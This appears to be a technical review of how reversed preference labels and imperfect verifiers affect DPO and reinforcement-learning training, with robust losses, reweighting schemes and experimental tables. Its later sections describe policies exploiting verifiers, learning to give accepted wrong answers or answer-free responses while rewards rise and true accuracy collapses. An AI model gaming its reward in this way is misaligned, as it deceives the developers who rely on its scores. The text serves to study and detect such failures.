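Early experiments suggested that reward models keep most of their accuracy even when many of their training pairs are reversed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. With 30% of the pairs reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. Accuracy here is how often a model scored the better response higher.

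These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing is already 50% accurate. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses more than a third of its advantage over guessing. If it kept only 78.9% of its accuracy, it would fall to about 55% and lose about three-quarters of that advantage.

Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that reversing more pairs moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 0.5, as the formula for the best margin implies. The models became less certain but often still ranked the responses correctly.

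If a developer uses the reward model to train a policy and keeps the penalty for drifting from the reference policy the same, the smaller score differences can lead to smaller changes in the policy.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) measured how reversed preference pairs affect the policy in a simple task. They had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, with higher scores for positive reviews. When they reversed 40% of the 10,000 training pairs, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.78 for a policy trained through a reward model, and from 0.99 to 0.88 for one trained with DPO.

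In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on a harder task, dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They trained Pythia 2.8B and measured how often its margin favoured the response people had preferred.

| Pairs reversed | DPO preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% |
| 10% | 62.3% |
| 20% | 61.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% |
| 40% | 55.2% |

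Reversing 20% of the pairs lowered performance by 2.4 percentage points, and reversing another 20% lowered it by a further 6.1. GPT-4 also compared each policy's responses with the dataset's chosen responses. It preferred the policy's response 54.4% of the time when the policy was trained with no reversed pairs, and 49.0% of the time when 40% of the pairs were reversed.

The data behind the 0% row already contains errors, because people often disagree about such dialogues. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 73% to 76% from earlier work on preference data. The reversals in these experiments therefore add to an unknown number of existing errors.

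### Reversals that depend on the example

Random errors leave most pairs correct for every kind of response, but a verifier's errors can be systematic. For example, it might always reject "Jicheng" because the reference is "Peking", even though both are names for Beijing.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated errors of this kind in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their model gave each pair a probability of being reversed, based on features such as response length and how predictable the text was. They reversed every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8, and set the model so that a chosen share of pairs passed this threshold. Pairs with certain features were therefore reversed consistently.

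The effect was clearest on HH_Golden, a set of dialogues in which the chosen response is usually far better than the rejected one. The table shows results for Pythia 1B trained with DPO. Accuracy is for clean test pairs, and the win rate is against the model before preference training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Pairs reversed | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
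| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

A policy that learned every label as given, including the reversed ones, would score about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on the clean test pairs. DPO came close to these figures, which suggests that it learned the pattern of the errors along with the true preference. It could not have learned such a pattern from random errors.

The generated responses got worse even faster. With only 10% of the pairs reversed, the policy's accuracy on prepared pairs was still 93.5%, but its responses lost to the untrained model's about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy on prepared pairs can therefore stay high even when training has made a policy's responses much worse.

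The results on UltraFeedback, a broader preference dataset, were less consistent. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.9% as the share of reversed pairs rose to 40%. The win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.4% when 20% of pairs were reversed, but then rose to about 64%. With larger models on the same dataset, increasing the share of reversed pairs from 20% to 40% reduced Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 62.9% to 56.1% and Mistral 7B's from 45.8% to 35.4%.

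### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows *e*, the loss can correct for it. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with *w* chosen and *l* rejected. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(w,l) = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2e}.$$

This robust DPO loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random reversals equals the DPO loss on the true order. Let $L_+$ be the DPO loss for the true order and $L_-$ the loss for the opposite order. The data show the true order with probability 1 − *e* and the opposite order with probability *e*, so the average is

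$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)L_+ - eL_-\big] + e\big[(1-e)L_- - eL_+\big]}{1-2e}$$

$$= \frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]L_+}{1-2e} = L_+.$$

Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, is an older and simpler approach. It adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(w,l) = (1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w).$$

Smoothing makes the policy less certain about every pair. Reversed pairs already do this, so smoothing adds to the effect. With 10% of the pairs reversed and a smoothing rate of 10%, the average loss is the same as that of ordinary DPO with 18% of the pairs reversed, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

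The next table compares the three losses with *e* at 10%. The gradient weight determines how strongly a pair pushes the policy towards its chosen response, and the table gives its value at the start of training.

| Loss | Gradient weight | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.500 | 2.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.400 | 1.5 |
| Robust DPO | 0.625 | no limit |

Robust DPO updates the model more strongly than DPO does on every pair, including the reversed ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it worse than DPO on an individual reversed pair. It does better on average because most pairs are correct.

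In their analysis, robust DPO also needs more data. If a fraction *e* of the pairs is reversed, it needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 when *e* is 10%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

In the film review task with 40% of the pairs reversed, robust DPO scored 0.99, as good as DPO on clean data. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, and DPO with label smoothing scored 0.83. Smoothing did help when Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to a reward model, raising the policy's score from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

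Robust DPO helped less on dialogues. When Wu and colleagues reversed 40% of the pairs, it had a preference accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 55.2% for DPO and 55.3% for label smoothing. Robust DPO recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy that DPO had lost. Film review sentiment is a single, easily recognised property, which may be why robust DPO recovered the whole loss there.

The loss uses one value of *e* for all pairs, so it becomes biased if some pairs are more likely to be reversed than others. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the pairs reversed according to their features, robust DPO's accuracy was 47.7%, below DPO's 51.9% and worse than guessing. On HH_Golden, robust DPO's accuracy was 56.8%, slightly below DPO's.

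### Why the robust loss does not correct tied pairs

The robust loss assumes that every pair has a true order, which the label either matches or reverses, but a tied pair has no true order. If the verifier ordered tied pairs at random, each order would occur half the time, and the correction would leave the average loss on these pairs the same as the average DPO loss. Both losses would pull the policy's margin on these pairs towards zero.

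The robust loss can make matters worse if the order of two wrong responses follows a feature such as length. Suppose the longer one is chosen ten times out of eleven, and a developer sets *e* to 10%. A perfect preference for length would produce the same pattern if slightly fewer than 10% of its labels were reversed. The loss therefore removes the limit on the margin by which the policy learns to prefer longer wrong answers.

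Choosing *e* is also difficult. With error rates of 5% on a question that the policy gets right one time in ten, 32% of the pairs are tied and only about 0.2% are reversed. Setting *e* to the true share of reversed pairs would hardly change the DPO loss, but setting it to 32% to count all the bad pairs would add about 0.9 to every pair's gradient weight, which is only 0.5 at the start of training in ordinary DPO.

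### Weighting each pair by its reliability

Another approach gives each pair its own weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced one such method, RW-DPO, in October 2026. If the policy gives probability *p* to the order in the data, RW-DPO models the chance of observing that order as

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

A pair with *w* = 1 has the same effect as in DPO, and one with *w* = 0 is treated as if its order were reversed. At *w* = ½ the expression is always one half, so the pair has no effect on the policy. This makes ½ the right weight for a tied pair whose order is random.

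RW-DPO starts with ordinary DPO training, then checks each pair's preference label against the policy's margin. The pair keeps a weight of 1 if the margin matches the label or contradicts it only slightly, and gets a lower weight if the margin contradicts it strongly. Training then continues with the new weights.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, some of which they reversed at random. A reward model compared each trained policy's responses with those of a policy trained by DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the two policies were equally good. They gave robust DPO and label smoothing the true share of reversed pairs. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method that treats pairs individually, estimates how likely each pair is to be correct, reversed or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses.

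| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than DPO throughout, as the calculation above suggests. Robust DPO recovered part of the lost performance. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did not decline, and did slightly better than DPO trained on the original labels. RW-DPO's apparent improvement at 30% is within the variation between its three training runs.

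It is less clear that these methods work by finding the reversed pairs. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only 30% to 31% of the reversed pairs, and of 11% to 13% of the others. At best, half of the pairs whose weight it reduced were reversed. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance, yet its policies were just as good. Both methods also helped when no pairs had been reversed. They may have corrected errors already in UltraFeedback, or only kept the policy from fitting individual pairs too closely.

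A single label also gives only limited evidence of whether it has been reversed. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu show that even if the true margin *d* of a pair is known, the best test for a reversal is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp|*d*|) when reversed and correct labels are equally likely. That is 27% for a margin of 1 and 10% for a margin of 2.2. A pipeline with a verifier can also get a second verdict from a different model.

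Simulations in the same paper show why errors that follow a feature are harder to correct. The researchers estimated a known preference from pairs, some reversed at random and some reversed according to an unrelated feature. Relative error measures the estimate's total distance from the true preference, while angle measures only how far its direction is off. Lower is better for both, and the last row shows the results with correct labels.

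| Method | Random: error | Random: angle | By feature: error | By feature: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |

The corrections mainly fixed the strength of the preference and hardly improved its direction. When the errors correlated with a feature of the answers, even RW-DPO removed only a small part of the bias. If a verifier favours long answers, correcting that bias before training is likely to work better than relying on the loss to correct it.

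Xu, Ye and colleagues proposed FA-DPO, which tries to model the bias directly. It uses features of the two responses to estimate the probability that each pair is reversed, and trains this estimate together with the policy. With 40% of the pairs reversed, its accuracy was 70.8% on UltraFeedback and 98.8% on HH_Golden, compared with 51.9% and 58.6% for DPO. The test suited the method, because the same kind of features determined which pairs were reversed. A developer who had audited a verifier separately on long and short responses could supply these probabilities instead of learning them from the pairs.

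### Reliability weights for factual pairs

Weighting preference pairs by the policy's margins may work poorly for factual questions. The margin measures how far training has moved the policy towards one response and away from another. In a dialogue dataset, many pairs reflect the same general preferences, so a pair that contradicts the rest is more likely to be wrong. But the policy can learn little about who scored against Argentina from pairs about other footballers. Its margin on a pair about that question may mostly reflect features common to many pairs, such as length, and the method could reduce the weight of a correct pair only because its chosen response is unusually short.

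The same problem would affect tied pairs. RW-DPO keeps full weight on any pair whose label matches the policy's own ranking of the two responses. If many tied pairs favour long responses, the policy will learn to rank long responses higher, and those pairs will keep their full weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu left guarantees for ties to future work, and their experiments with language models introduced only random reversals.

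A developer who knows the verifier's error rates could set the weights without the policy's margins. If a pair has probability *c* of being correct and *t* of being tied, and the order of tied pairs is random, the right weight is *c* + *t*/2. For the hard question above, *c* is 67.5% and *t* is 32.4%, so the weight is 0.84. For a question that the policy gets right half the time, it is 0.95. This calculation uses the policy's accuracy on each question, which the developer can estimate from the verifier's acceptance rate, but it does not correct for ties that favour long responses.

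Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Dr. DPO, which needs no estimate of the error rate. At its default setting, it multiplies each pair's gradient weight by a factor proportional to the probability that the policy gives to the labeled order, so pairs that strongly contradict the policy count less. With 40% of the pairs reversed, Dr. DPO had the highest preference accuracy of the five methods compared, at 58.8%. Its win rate was higher with 40% reversed (61.7%) than with none reversed (56.7%). Reversing labels should not improve a policy, so differences of a few points in such win rates deserve caution.

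### Preferences from a very small model

In the experiments described so far, researchers introduced the errors themselves. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, studied the errors that a weak model makes. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They then used it to label which response was better in each of the remaining pairs, and trained larger models on those labels with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same larger models on the original human labels for the same pairs.

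The policies had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. A separate reward model scored the policies trained on OPT-125M's choices about as high as those trained on human choices, and sometimes higher. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts and chose each about half the time. With so few prompts, this comparison could have missed a difference of up to about ten points either way.

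Tao and Li also kept the policy fixed at OPT-1.3B and changed the model that labelled the pairs. OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, all trained on the human labels, led to nearly equal results. GPT-4, which was only prompted, did worse than OPT-125M in some cases. This suggests that training on the task can matter more than size, but it does not show that a small model would match a trained frontier model.

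The human choices were also an unreliable standard. When OPT-125M and the human annotators disagreed, OPT-125M chose the better response nearly half the time. Its mistakes may have been no worse for training than the annotators'.

A follow-up from March 2026 makes use of the weak model's confidence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model to score each response. If the two scores in a pair differ by Δ, the pair's loss is multiplied by

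$$C = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1.$$

A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0, and a pair whose chosen response has a 90% chance of being better has a weight of 0.8. If these probabilities are accurate, the weight equals 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the chance that this particular pair is reversed. The method therefore reduces the influence of pairs with similar scores before the policy trains on them, while RW-DPO can reduce a pair's influence only once the policy's margins are available.

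Afzali and colleagues report that a policy trained this way with human labels for 20% of the data outperformed one trained by ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it. The small models had 125 million or 500 million parameters. In a simpler test, training on only the 30% of pairs about which the small model was most confident also produced better policies than training on human labels. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

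Neither study measured factual correctness. A small model can learn from examples to recognise a polite or harmless response, because the same qualities recur across many conversations, but it can't learn facts such as who scored against Argentina that way. A reference answer would supply the fact. However, Tao and Li's small model did not have to compare answers with references, so its success at judging helpfulness is little evidence that it could.

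Errors also differ in their consequences. Choosing the worse of two responses does little harm when they are almost equally helpful, but on a factual question, two responses can look equally good even though one names the wrong person. Both studies also used reward models or GPT-4 to judge general quality, so a policy that wrote more appealing answers but got more facts wrong could have gone undetected.

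Confidence weights would also work differently with a verifier that accepts or rejects each response. Such a verifier may be as confident in accepting the two-name answer as in rejecting "Virgil van Dijk", and the resulting tied pair would receive nearly full weight, because confidence weights help only with errors that the verifier is unsure about.

Tao and Li's comparison of four labelling models comes closest to showing how a verifier's quality affects the finished policy. No experiment described here tests this on factual questions by changing only the verifier and keeping the DPO recipe fixed. The effect on factual accuracy of replacing a frontier verifier with a small one therefore has to be inferred from error rates, calculations and experiments on other kinds of preference.

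## What happens when the verifier scores answers during reinforcement learning

A set of preference pairs contains a fixed number of verifier mistakes, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the number can grow as the policy changes. If the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to give that kind of answer more often.

The simplified policy from the previous section can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Suppose that when asked which Dutch player scored against Argentina, it answers "Wout Weghorst" 20% of the time, "Virgil van Dijk" 40% and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" 40%. Only the first answer is correct, but the verifier always accepts the first and third and always rejects the second. It therefore accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.5.

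Training moves probability away from "Virgil van Dijk", and the more common of the two accepted answers gains faster. The correct answer rises to about 23%, then falls to about 11%. By then, "Virgil van Dijk" has dropped to 1% and the policy gives the two-name answer 88% of the time. The verifier's false positive rate has risen from 50% to 99%, although the verifier has not changed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for correct answers. When several earn the same reward, the one that was most likely at the start eventually takes over.

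### Random errors slow the policy down

Random errors are less harmful. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether a response is correct. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − *b* and a wrong one earns *a*, so the difference is 1 − *a* − *b*, or J. With a perfect verifier the difference is 1, so random errors multiply it by J.

GRPO, the training method described in the first section, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. The subtraction does not affect the contrast, but the division does. If a share *x* of the responses is correct, the verifier accepts a share *y* = *a* + J*x*, and in a large group the contrast becomes

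$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sqrt{y(1-y)}},$$

where *A* is the normalised reward, or advantage. Dividing this by the contrast under a perfect verifier gives the relative speed of learning:

$$\text{speed} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{y(1-y)}}.$$

The learning speed also equals the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the truth. For the hypothetical verifier with a 41% false positive rate and a 1% false negative rate, the speed is 0.46 when a fifth of the responses are correct and 0.69 when nine-tenths are. For the hypothetical verifier with rates of 10% and 6%, the speeds are 0.76 and 0.72. As with preference pairs, a high false positive rate does the most damage on hard questions, where few responses are correct.

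Rad and colleagues conclude that the sign of J determines the outcome of training. If J is positive, correct responses gain probability until the policy produces nothing else. A lower J only slows this down, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is zero, the policy drifts without a consistent direction, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Even with a positive J, the policy must sometimes produce a correct response for training to reinforce.

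They tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then changed some of the verdicts at random. The policy wrote eight programs per problem and trained for two passes through the data, with five runs for each setting. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The last column in the table shows the contrast between correct and wrong responses in a group of eight, as a share of the contrast with a perfect verifier, if the policy has a 12.8% chance of solving each problem.

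| *a* | *b* | J | Final accuracy | Change in points | Calculated starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 61% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 33% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 | −8% |

The policy improved whenever J was positive, and the gains match the calculated speeds fairly well. In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, so J alone does not determine the speed. Rad and colleagues connect this to their analysis of the final phase of training, but that analysis predicts faster convergence when *b* is zero, and the run with a *b* of zero did worse. The calculation for the start of training explains the result better, because these policies were still wrong most of the time.

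The collapse at a J of −0.1 is much larger than such a weak signal should cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer programs, which the system cuts off and scores as wrong. The verifier would then reject more correct work, and J would fall further. They could not confirm that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one, because two passes through the data were too few.

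### Whole groups and single responses

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained policies on Python problems with deliberately wrong verdicts. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation, from MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests a program passes.

In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the researchers used a fixed probability to decide whether to reverse every test result for all 16 responses in the group. Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 percentage point of its performance with no reversals when up to 20% of the groups were reversed, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40%, its best score was 8 points lower. The researchers warn that these are averages over a few runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points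 to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to fewer than half of the groups, the others outweigh it. But a verifier that misjudges one response does not usually misjudge the other fifteen as well. A comparison at an error rate of 10% (J = 0.8) suggests that separate errors do more harm:

| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B, best reward | GLM4 9B, best reward |
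|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The fourth row is closest to a factual pipeline, where each response receives one verdict. Its losses of almost 4 points are larger than the loss from reversing 30% of whole groups, but most settings in the table had only one or two runs.

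Plesner and colleagues also tried multiple-choice science questions, where a program compared the chosen letter with the correct one. Qwen3 8B started at 54.0% and reached 60.0% without errors, 60.4% with 5% of the groups reversed and 60.3% with 30% reversed. Each figure comes from one run, and the errors all affected whole groups.

### Model verifiers on coding tasks

Plesner and colleagues then used language models instead of running the tests. The verifier received the program and a test with its expected output, and predicted whether the program would pass. It had no reference answer to compare with the program, so it had to work out what the code would do, which is harder than deciding whether two names refer to the same person.

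| Source of the reward | Runs | Best validation reward | Last validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |

All validation scores came from executed tests, and the untrained policy scored 0.487. The validation score of the policy trained with the 4B verifier peaked after about 40 steps, then fell while the verifier's rewards on the training problems kept rising. Both verifiers had a recall above 90%, so they rejected few correct results. The 4B verifier had lower precision, so a larger share of the results it accepted were wrong.

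This fits the idea that false positives caused the decline, but the experiment cannot establish it. The researchers measured each verifier on responses from the policy trained with it. Precision depends on how many responses are correct, so a worse policy would lower a verifier's precision even if *a* and *b* stayed the same. They also did only one run per verifier. For these reasons, Plesner and colleagues do not claim that a verifier is safe to use above any particular accuracy.

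Some of the improvement over 0.487 may also have come from better formatting. In the runs with reversed groups, the researchers kept the penalty for responses without a code block unchanged. When they reversed half of the groups, which removed the information about correctness, the policy still reached an average best score of 0.599.

The larger verifier, like the one in Moon's study, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it needs about as much computation per token as the 4B model.

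### A more accurate verifier can be a worse reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* compares rule-based and model-based rewards for maths. Rule-based verifiers accept almost no wrong answers, but they reject more correct ones as the policy gets stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers can take many forms. A fixed rule-based verifier's false negative rate can therefore rise during training.

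The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR maths dataset. A rule-based checker scored each response first, and a language model rechecked the ones it rejected. The table gives the language model's recall on correct responses that the rules had missed, the combined system's recall, and the trained policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks. Before this training, the policy averaged 41.0 on those benchmarks.

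| Model that rechecked rejections | Recall on missed responses | Combined recall | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 58% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, another fine-tuned 1.5B model | 80% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

Adding an ordinary 1.5B model to the rule-based verifier raised the policy's score by 2.3 points. General-verifier recovered far more of the correct answers that the rules missed, but the policy did no better with it. One reason is that the rules already accepted most correct answers, so General-verifier's 30-point advantage in recall on the rest made a difference of only about 2 points to the combined system's recall.

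The fine-tuned version of the first model failed for a different reason. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a separate check, gave the policy's responses lower and lower scores. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. Some model verifiers accept responses that contain no answer, and policies have learned to exploit this during training. An accuracy test on ordinary responses does not reveal the weakness, because responses with no answer rarely appear before training.

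The same fine-tuned verifier also harmed training on other data. On a second maths dataset, the policy's best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. After training on general science questions, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, down slightly from 36.4% before training. Rules alone raised the score to 41.4% and general-verifier raised it to 45.0%, which shows that recovering false negatives helps more when the rules miss over half of the correct answers.

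xVerify, which Chen and colleagues trained to return a verdict without reasoning, held up better. When the 3B version rechecked the rules' rejections, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, with no late collapse. The policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary 1.5B model and 15.3% for rules alone. The run supports using direct verdicts in RLVR, but it covers one policy and the paper reports only this benchmark for it.

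xVerify's higher accuracy could not have made a large difference here. It recovered 65% of the correct responses that the rules had missed on DeepScaleR, which raised combined recall to 97.7%, less than a point above the untrained model's 96.8%. For names and dates, where string rules miss more correct answers, a better model verifier would have more room to help.

Lee and colleagues found that reasoning could greatly improve accuracy on factual answers, but in these results, verifiers that reason in writing were generally easier to exploit than xVerify, which gives direct verdicts. A developer building preference pairs from an ordinary policy has more reason to favor accuracy over resistance to exploitation, because that policy has not trained against the verifier.

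### Errors that repeat

*Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, March 2026) seems to contradict the title of Plesner and colleagues' paper. Plesner and colleagues describe Zhu and Kang's paper as a rebuttal to earlier findings that Qwen models can learn maths even from incorrect rewards.

Part of the disagreement may come from the type of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so if a problem's reward was reversed once, it was likely to be right the next time. Errors in a dataset, such as wrong reference answers, stay the same. Suppose a verifier with an *a* of 10% and a *b* of 6% is given a wrong reference answer. It rejects about 90% of correct responses and accepts 94% of wrong responses that repeat the reference's mistake. If half of the policy's wrong responses repeat it, *a* is 52% and J is −0.42.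 Training then makes the policy worse on that question every time it appears. If 5% of the questions in the dataset were like this, the average J would still be 0.78.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifier errors that depended on the format of a maths answer. The simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong responses and rejected 5% of correct ones in some formats and 45% in others. It always gave the same verdict on the same response. J, the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for wrong ones, was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, depending on the format. Because J was positive in every format, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B should have improved if J alone decided the outcome, but its average on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

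The reason is not obvious, because even in the less favoured formats the verifier accepted correct responses more often than wrong ones. The result shows that a positive J does not guarantee improvement when errors depend on more than correctness. It does not settle the wider disagreement, because the tasks also differ and none of these studies compares repeated and newly drawn errors at the same rate.

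An accuracy threshold is therefore hard to justify. A 2026 survey reports that verifiers with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. Qwen3-1.7B scores 81.1% and Qwen3-4B scores 92.0% on the standard set of *VerifyBench*. Half of the responses in that set are correct, so these scores correspond to J values of 0.62 and 0.84. Random errors at a J of 0.62 should only slow learning. If a verifier of that quality made a policy worse, its errors probably favoured certain kinds of wrong answers. The threshold would then depend on those errors and on the policy, and a different verifier with the same accuracy might do no harm.

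### Correcting the rewards during training

A developer who knows *a* and *b* can also apply the correction for a measured accuracy to a single reward. Cai and colleagues replace the reward *r* with (*r* − *a*)/J, which averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. However, GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in the update without normalising them.

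Their second method needs only *b*. It gives each accepted response a weight of *b* and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − *b*). The average weight of a correct response is

$$(1-b)\,b - b\,(1-b) = 0,$$

and that of a wrong response is

$$a\,b - (1-a)(1-b) = -(1-a-b) = -J.$$

On average, the update pushes only against wrong responses, which moves probability to the correct ones.

The pipeline estimates *b* during training by sending a random share of the rule-based verifier's rejections to TinyV, the small verifier described in the section on costs. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and reject 600. The pipeline sends 60 of the rejected responses to TinyV, which accepts 6. This suggests that the rules rejected about 60 of 460 correct responses, so *b* is about 13%. The pipeline repeats this at each step and averages over recent steps, so the estimate can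 follow changes in the policy.

The small model's own errors affect the estimate. If it accepted 10% of wrong responses and rejected 6% of correct ones, it would accept about 11 of the 60, and the estimate of *b* would rise to 22%. A developer who has audited the small model can correct for this. The error may not matter much, because Cai and colleagues found that the second method worked about equally well with estimates from 10% to 30% when the true rate was 20%.

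They compared several sources of reward on maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks in per cent.

| Policy | Before training | Rules | Language model alone | Rules, with TinyV rechecking rejections | Same, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
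| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction gave the best results for all four policies. Using a language model alone was always worse than using rules, and it left Llama below its starting point. Adding TinyV's verdicts to the rules also reduced the average for three of the four policies. TinyV may have accepted enough wrong answers to outweigh the correct ones it recovered. But in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a similar combination of rules and a small model helped, so the benefit probably depends on the model and on the responses it rechecks.

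It is less certain that the correction worked by removing the effect of the errors. The corrected runs also skipped GRPO's normalisation, which could have changed the results by itself. One reason to suspect this is that, in the test with format-dependent errors, the two corrections raised the average from 17.6% to 31.2% and 31.9%, even though neither treated the formats differently and so could not remove the bias between them. A run with the same weights but no estimate of the error rates would help separate the two explanations.

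No single value of *b* can correct for a policy that has learned to exploit a verifier, because *a* is then rising on a particular kind of response. A developer can check for exploitation by having a different verifier score a sample of new responses at regular intervals. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used GPT-4o to do this for responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With short answers and direct verdicts, such a check would cost about \$1.70 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. If the training reward rises while the second verifier's scores stay level or fall, the developer can stop the run and have people read the responses on which the two verifiers disagree.
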